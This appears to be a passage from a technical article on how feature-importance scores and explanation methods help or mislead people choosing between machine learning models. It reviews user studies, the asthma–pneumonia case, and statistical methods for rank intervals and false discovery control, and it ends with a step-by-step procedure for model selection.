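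In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photos with the patches important to each prediction highlighted, and answered again.

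| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is convincing because the students named the actual flaw. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because no group saw explanations of a good classifier. A second, closer look might have lowered trust in that one too. The flaw was also easy to recognize, since everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

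### When both models look sensible

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that such experiments work because the bad model is obviously bad. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable instead of whether it is logical. In a choice between models, it would lead people to pick whichever explanation looks more like their own reasoning. That helps them choose if only one model looks sensible, but not if both do.

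The test used three neural networks that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The high-quality model was a standard network trained for the task. The medium-quality model was a smaller network that scored about 20 points lower on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. The low-quality model had learned to find the last word of the question in the passage and give its first occurrence as the answer.

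Participants saw the same question and passage twice, once for each model, with the ten words most important to that model's output highlighted. They then chose the model they thought would do better. The highlights came from either gradients, which measure the slope of the model's output with respect to each word, or Integrated Gradients. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

| Choice | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
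|---|---|---|
| High or low quality | 89% | 95% |
| High or medium quality | 85% | 52% |

With Integrated Gradients, people did no better than chance at spotting a 20-point difference that a small validation set would have revealed. They complained in half of their comments that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% of comments with gradients.

The results come from 1,440 judgements by only 48 people. If González and colleagues divided the people evenly, each figure in the table comes from about twelve of them, so a few careless participants could have changed it. Still, a drop from 95% to 52% is large.

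People did learn from highlights in a separate experiment, where 123 participants tried to predict a model's answers. Without highlights, they matched the low-quality model's answers 16% of the time, because they kept giving the correct answer instead. They matched 69% with gradients and 58% with Integrated Gradients. So people can work out even a strange rule from importance scores, at least if they see the model's actual answer after each attempt, but deciding which of two plausible models is better is a different skill.

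González and colleagues also suggest that Integrated Gradients may have described the models more faithfully. If so, the more accurate explanations led to worse choices, because they included words that affected the network's output but made no sense to the participants. An expert might have made better use of these explanations. But a user can't assume that the method that best describes a model will also best help people choose.

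### Spurious features that nobody expects

In the husky experiment, the students could see the snow in every photo. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photos of dogs.

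A model counted as spurious if adding the feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. This test showed whether each model actually relied on the feature.

For images with the tag, they first measured how closely each importance map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Four gradient-based methods produced the maps, and the table gives the range over the four.

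| Task | Spurious model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model did not use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A user who rejected every model whose map highlighted the tag would therefore reject good models too. The fault lies in the score itself, so expertise in dogs or X-rays would not fix it.

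All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, unsurprisingly, because a map shows which part of the image the model uses but not which feature of that part. A highlighted background could mean blur, grass or a kennel. The user must also happen to see an image that contains the spurious feature. If the hospital tag appears only on some X-rays, the maps for the others can't highlight it.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been warned about possible spurious features. The study tested importance maps from a method called SmoothGrad; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names; and a method that shows the training images that most influenced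 a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because a median of 3 isn't a rejection, and that only TCAV worked with one. Their standard is right for deciding whether to use a particular model, but a little harsh for choosing between two, because the user only needs to rate the better one higher. Without a warning, the median rating was one point higher for the normal model when users saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, and the two models tied when users saw no explanation. The medians don't show how many individuals would have ranked the two correctly,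 though, and a one-point difference on a five-point scale is a crude signal.

The warning didn't widen the one-point gap with SmoothGrad or TCAV. It lowered the normal model's median from 4 to 3 with TCAV and with no explanation, and it lowered the spurious model's median only with TCAV. TCAV worked only if the user named the right concept to test, which requires already suspecting the tag.

A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious features and suggests, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective. Its measure evaluates only the explanations, so it doesn't show what people do with them.

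### What practitioners do with the scores

Crowd workers and students may not represent the people who choose models for a living. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 to see how they used two popular tools to find common problems in data and models. One tool was the SHAP software package. The other fits generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, so a user can plot each feature's effect. The data scientists didn't understand the tools well, misused them, and couldn't use them effectively to debug models.

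This result matters more than a similar one for laypeople would. An additive model's plots show exactly what the model does, so in that case the problem was how people read the score rather than any inaccuracy in it.

Practitioners also have to decide which score to read. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same model's refusal of a loan, which disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal. The data scientist would trust the prediction only if shown the explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards it.

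Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. The explanations were for a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven features. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on and why. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

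- One method was better in general, for example because it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. The theory behind SHAP, which sounds like the best reason, guarantees a fair division of credit but doesn't make SHAP a reliable guide to how a prediction will change.

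Relying on intuition is worse, because users who discard surprising explanations will see only those in which the model relies on sensible features, whatever features it actually uses. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". Such an explanation may be wrong, but users should check before discarding it.

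Krishna and colleagues report that in 86% of responses about daily work, practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to settle disagreements between explanations or had no way to settle them. This figure covers only the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. The sample is small, and practitioners' habits may have improved since 2022, but the interviews suggest that the problem is common.

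### Does sensible reliance predict good performance?

Even if the score is right and the person reads it correctly, the model they approve of could still do badly in use. In the newsgroup experiment, removing suspicious words raised accuracy on the web pages by about 12 points. But the cleaned classifier's accuracy still fell from 88.6% on the posts to 69.0% on the web pages, so much of the drop didn't come from the words that somebody had recognised as bad.

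A model that relies on sensible features can still fail. In the thermometer example, an engineer who saw that model B uses both thermometers would probably approve, but B is the worse choice if somebody moves the second one.

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested the link between reliance and performance without human participants. They trained a neural network on one set of questions and ran it on three new sets. A second model then predicted whether each answer was correct. One version of the second model used general information, such as the network's confidence and the kinds of words in the text. Another also used the LIME weights, for example how much weight fell on proper nouns in the question.

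At each cutoff, the network answers only the questions on which the second model is most confident. Each version's score is the average quality of those answers, averaged over all cutoffs.

| New questions | Without LIME weights | With LIME weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with an added sentence designed to mislead | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Knowing what the network relied on helped to predict whether it would be right. The gain was large only when someone had tried to fool the network, and small on the two more natural sets. The second model also had to learn which kinds of reliance were good, using 500 new questions with known answers, though it still gained something from LIME with 100. A person who inspects a model has to know already which kinds of reliance are good.

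If users have labelled cases from the new setting, they can measure each candidate's accuracy on them. Testing the two newsgroup classifiers on 100 labelled web pages would identify the better one about 96% of the time, assuming the classifiers' errors are independent. In that situation, explanations are more useful for repairing a model than for choosing one. Inspecting explanations is most valuable when nobody can get labelled cases, or when getting them would be dangerous.

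### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the 1990s that faced this problem. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

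Another method, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, while 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. If hospitals give every patient with asthma intensive care, a model that predicts 5% for these patients is correct, and more records from the same hospitals would confirm it. But if a hospital sends these patients home because of the prediction, 20% of them die. The validation data can't show this because they come from hospitals that didn't use the model. Someone would have to send patients with asthma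 home to collect data that could show it.

The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky and chose the logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could see the coefficient for asthma and change it. They could probably have corrected the neural network for asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about.

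This is the clearest case of inspection changing a choice for a good reason, but it is unusual. The researchers saw the flaw in a different model, not in the neural network itself, and inferred that the network had probably learned it too. That was a guess, since equally accurate models can rely on different features, but it was reasonable because the pattern in the data was so clear.

An importance ranking might also have hidden the problem. Asthma is a sensible feature for predicting deaths from pneumonia, so a doctor who saw it ranked near the top would probably have approved. The error was in the direction of the effect, which permutation importance doesn't show. Caruana and colleagues instead used additive models and plotted the effect of each feature on risk. The plots showed the asthma pattern again, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

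## How can a ranking be tested before it decides a choice?

A person who inspects a model usually sees one importance ranking, but recomputing it on a different sample of cases can change the order. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained a boosted tree model on bicycle rental data, then used 1,000 samples of 50 cases to rank the features of that same model by average absolute SHAP value. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, with the month and working-day features in different places, appeared in 29.1%.

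### Where the error comes from

An estimated score can be off for three reasons:

- Finite sample: the user computes the score on some cases, and other cases would give another score.
- Random training: a new seed or training sample gives a different model, which may rely on different features.
- Random approximation: many scores are estimates even for a fixed model and fixed cases, because the software shuffles a feature only a few times or samples only some of the sets in a Shapley value.

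Using more cases reduces sampling error, and more computation reduces approximation error. Randomness in training causes an error only if the user reads the score as a fact about the data or the training procedure.

An example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of the library's manual, shows how easily two features can swap places. A linear model predicts the progression of diabetes, and the score is the drop in the share of variance explained after shuffling a feature. These are the top four features over 30 shuffles:

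| Feature | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| s5, a blood measurement | 0.204 | 0.050 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.176 | 0.048 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 0.023 |

Suppose the scores vary independently and roughly normally. The difference between s5 and BMI then has a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.069, so a single shuffle ranks BMI above s5 about one time in three. Averaging 30 shuffles cuts the standard deviation to 0.013, so the mean difference is 2.2 standard errors above zero.

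### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini turn repeated scores into an interval for each feature's rank. They test every pair of features for a difference in average score, in both directions. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower.

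With many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. One correction, Holm's procedure, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. The four diabetes features require twelve tests. Five differences pass easily. With seven tests left, the difference between s5 and BMI would need a p-value below 0.05/7 = 0.007, but its p-value is about 0.02. So s5 and BMI could each rank first or second, blood pressure is third and sex is fourth.

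Together, the intervals should contain all the true ranks at least 95% of the time. A user who wants the top k features can keep every feature whose interval reaches the top k, and this selection will include all of the true top k at least 95% of the time. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the intervals were wider than necessary, covering the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%. The guarantee can fail if a few cases have extremely large scores.

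The intervals cover only the error from the step that the user repeats. All 30 shuffles in the diabetes example used the same validation set of 111 patients, so they don't show how the scores would differ with another 111 patients. To include the error from the choice of patients, the user has to treat each patient's score as one repetition.

The repetitions can also be separately trained models. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with random forests for the COMPAS data, and the order of the features was still uncertain after ten forests of about equal accuracy. Training more forests narrows the intervals, but these are for the rank of a feature's average score across forests, which may not match its rank in any single forest.

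### Confidence intervals for refitting importance

Someone deciding whether to stop measuring a feature needs to know how large its refitting importance is, and how uncertain the estimate is. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, construct a confidence interval as follows:

1. Divide the cases into K parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to train one model with all the features and one without xj. Compute both losses on the part left out.
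3. Average the difference in loss over all n cases. If s is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% interval is the average ± 1.96s/√n.

The interval can work even though the models in step 2 are imperfect, because the best predictor has the lowest possible loss and small departures from it raise the loss very little. Under squared loss, predictions that are off by ε raise the loss by ε². If the models' typical error shrinks faster than n to the power −¼, its effect on the loss shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the interval is valid in large samples. The error of flexible methods may not shrink that fast when there are many features.

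The interval also fails when the true importance is zero, which is often the case the user cares about. With 1,000 thermometer readings, the interval for x1 is about 0.19 ± 0.03. For x2, however, the models with and without the feature make nearly identical predictions, so the estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution.

Williamson and colleagues solve this by computing the two losses on separate halves of the data, so the errors no longer cancel. The interval for x2 becomes about 0 ± 0.04, but the one for x1 doubles in width, to 0.19 ± 0.06. They also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds some minimum that matters in practice, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial importance statistically significant.

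*Feature Importance* instead widens the ordinary interval at each end by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n. For the thermometers this adds 0.035, so it also roughly doubles the width of the interval for x1. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who wrote the paper, call all such remedies ad hoc and know of no interval that is valid everywhere and as narrow as possible where the importance is zero.

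They also show that an interval can be narrow and wrong. In a simulation with 21 correlated features, standard random forests underestimated a rescaled version of refitting importance, and the error grew with the correlation. Repeating the computation would give similar wrong answers. In such cases the interval covers the method's average estimate, which may be far from the true importance. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its errors fixed the problem, but this was a favourable test because the true relationship was linear.

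### Finding a stable top k

Many users need only the top few features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, reduce approximation error by sampling until the top K features are clear. Stopping as soon as an ordinary test gives p < 0.05 would be a mistake, because repeated testing will eventually produce a significant result by chance.

One of their methods therefore uses a sequential test. After each batch of samples, it computes how many times more likely the scores are if the current order is right than if it is wrong. With error rates of 10% in both directions, sampling stops when this ratio reaches 9. There is then at least a 90% probability that the top K are the ones unlimited computation would give for the same model, assuming that the scores are independent, unbiased and normal with known variances. Near-ties need many more samples,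 since halving the gap between two scores roughly quadruples the number required.

*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) also addresses the error from finite samples and training. Its algorithm, RAMPART, trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features, and ranks the features in each. It averages each feature's ranks, drops the lower half of the features, and repeats this on the rest, so the remaining features get a growing share of the computation. In simulations with 500 features, ten of which mattered, RAMPART ranked the top features more accurately than SHAP, permutation importance or the models' built-in scores.

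RAMPART is guaranteed to find the right top k features in the right order with high probability, provided that the top k have no ties and the small models tend to rank a more important feature above a less important one, whether or not both are in the same model. The guarantee also requires many models. For 500 features, ten per model and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 140 million, up to an unknown constant. The simulations used about 10,000, so the evidence for RAMPART comes from its performance in them, not from the theorem.

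Correlated features are a greater concern for model selection. Suppose x1 and x2 are correlated, there are 500 features, and each small model sees ten. Less than 2% of the models that include x2 also include x1. In the rest, x2 serves as a proxy for x1, so it will rank almost as high. The ranking is stable, but it shows which features predict well without the others, not which ones a full model needs or which ones A and B use.

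### Limiting false discoveries

A laboratory that follows up a list of 50 genes can accept a few irrelevant ones if it knows roughly how many to expect. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) control this rate without retraining the model for each feature.

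The method trains a model on part of the data and randomly splits the remaining cases in two, with a new split for each feature. It computes the loss on one half with the feature replaced by a constant, and on the other half with the real values. The score is the first loss minus the second, averaged over several rounds of training. This score is then multiplied by a weight that is larger for features whose replacement raises the loss most.

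Replacing a useless feature doesn't change the loss on average, so its score is equally likely to fall above or below zero. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ α,

where α is the false discovery rate the user will accept. If 20 features score above t and three below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is 15%.

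Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 300 features and a target of 20%. They compared it with a method based on knockoffs, the artificial copies that keep the correlations between features. The table gives the share of relevant features each method found.

| Relevant features | New method, 400 cases | Knockoffs, 400 cases | New method, 1,000 cases | Knockoffs, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
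| 5% | 94% | 27% | 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 48% | 18% | 96% | 99% |
| 20% | 9% | 7% | 59% | 96% |

Both the new method and knockoffs kept false discoveries close to or below the target. The new method is better when few features matter and data are scarce, and knockoffs are better when many features matter and there are enough cases. In another simulation, with heavy-tailed and strongly correlated data, false discoveries reached 30% with knockoffs but stayed near 20% with the new method.

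The guarantee holds only as the numbers of cases, features and strong signals grow and the fitted model approaches the best possible predictor, which B never does. Setting x2 to 1.645, the constant that Wen and colleagues recommend, raises B's loss by 0.88, so x2 would look like a discovery. That would be a false discovery about the data, although the rise in loss correctly shows that B relies on x2.

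### Bad models and training data

The scikit-learn manual warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model may be very important in a good one. For example, a model whose prediction is x2 gives x1 a permutation importance of zero, although x1 is the best predictor available. The linear diabetes model explains only 36% of the variance in new patients, so its ranking is weak evidence about diabetes.

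Scores also depend on whether the user computes them on training or held-out data. Suppose a user trains a linear model on 25 cases, and one of the features, z, is pure noise with variance 1. By chance, z correlates slightly with the errors in the training data, so the model becomes x1 + 0.1z.

| | Loss | Loss after shuffling z | Importance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
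| Held-out data | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

On the training data, z appears to help because the model has fitted noise. On held-out data, shuffling z doesn't change the error it adds. The held-out score correctly shows that z has no predictive value, but it doesn't show that the model ignores z. A high score only on the training data is a sign of overfitting, so it is worth computing the score on both datasets.

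### Checks on the choice itself

The statistical tools above measure how certain a score is. A user can be certain of a score and still choose the wrong model, so the choice needs its own checks.

An easy control is to add a column of random numbers, retrain the model and see where the column ranks. Features that score below it are probably not worth keeping. But a single random column is too easy to beat. If the data contain 40 useless features that behave like it, at least one of them will outscore it 98% of the time (40 out of 41). Several random columns are better, and each should have as many distinct values as the features it is compared with, since impurity importance favours features with more possible splits. The control also fails to flag features like x2, which easily outscore random numbers because they are correlated with something useful. Knockoffs are a better control for those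 features.

Scoring correlated features as a group keeps a user from discarding all of them. *Feature Importance* suggests starting with one feature, adding the one most correlated with it, recomputing the refitting score, and repeating. For the thermometers, the score rises from 0.19 for x1 alone to 1.00 for the pair. The score cannot fall as the group grows, so a large group can score high without being important for its size. Grouping also hides how a model divides its reliance among the features. Shuffling both thermometers together raises A's loss by 2.00 and B's by 1.90, so the models look almost the same.

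Retraining with new seeds and new samples shows which features the training procedure tends to use. But neither agreement between runs nor a high reliability score across different models shows that the shared features are a good basis for predictions.

The most direct check is to measure each model's loss on cases where the suspect feature no longer predicts the outcome. The user can shuffle the feature, edit the cases (for example by adding a hospital tag to other X-rays), or collect data from somewhere the link doesn't hold. Sometimes the existing data already contain suitable cases. For example, the two thermometers differ by more than 1 on about 2.5% of days, and on those days A's loss is still 0.25, but B's is 0.59. Testing on those days avoids the impossible combinations that shuffling can create, although 1,000 validation cases would include only about 25 such days.

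Every version of this check tests a feature that someone already suspects is spurious, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. A model that passes when the feature's link to the outcome disappears may still fail when the link reverses or a sensor drifts.

A supplier can also design a model to look harmless on common importance scores, so scores from anyone with a stake in the choice are weak evidence.

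### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question. Decide whether it concerns one fitted model, the training procedure or the data, and list what might change once the model is in use.
2. Compare the candidates' losses on validation data, and reject any that would be unacceptable even if nothing changed.
3. Pick the score that fits the question. For a feature that might lose its link with the others, use permutation importance. For a measurement the user might stop collecting, use refitting importance.
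4. Compute the score on held-out cases, repeat it over whatever is random, and treat features with overlapping rank intervals as tied.
5. Score strongly correlated features as a group as well as individually.
6. Measure each candidate's loss on cases where the suspect features have lost their link with the outcome.
7. Weigh the losses by how likely each change is, choose a model, and run it once on the untouched test data.

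For A and B, the question is what happens to each model if somebody moves a thermometer. A is clearly better on 1,000 validation cases, but B's loss of 0.30 is low enough that B is still worth considering. Permutation importance suits this question, and it is 0 for x2 in A and 0.45 in B. The group scores show that both models would fail badly if somebody moved both thermometers. B does worse on days when the readings disagree, which confirms the difference on real cases. If only the second thermometer is likely to move, A is the better choice. If the first is just as likely to move, B or a weighted average of the two readings is better, unless such accidents are rare.
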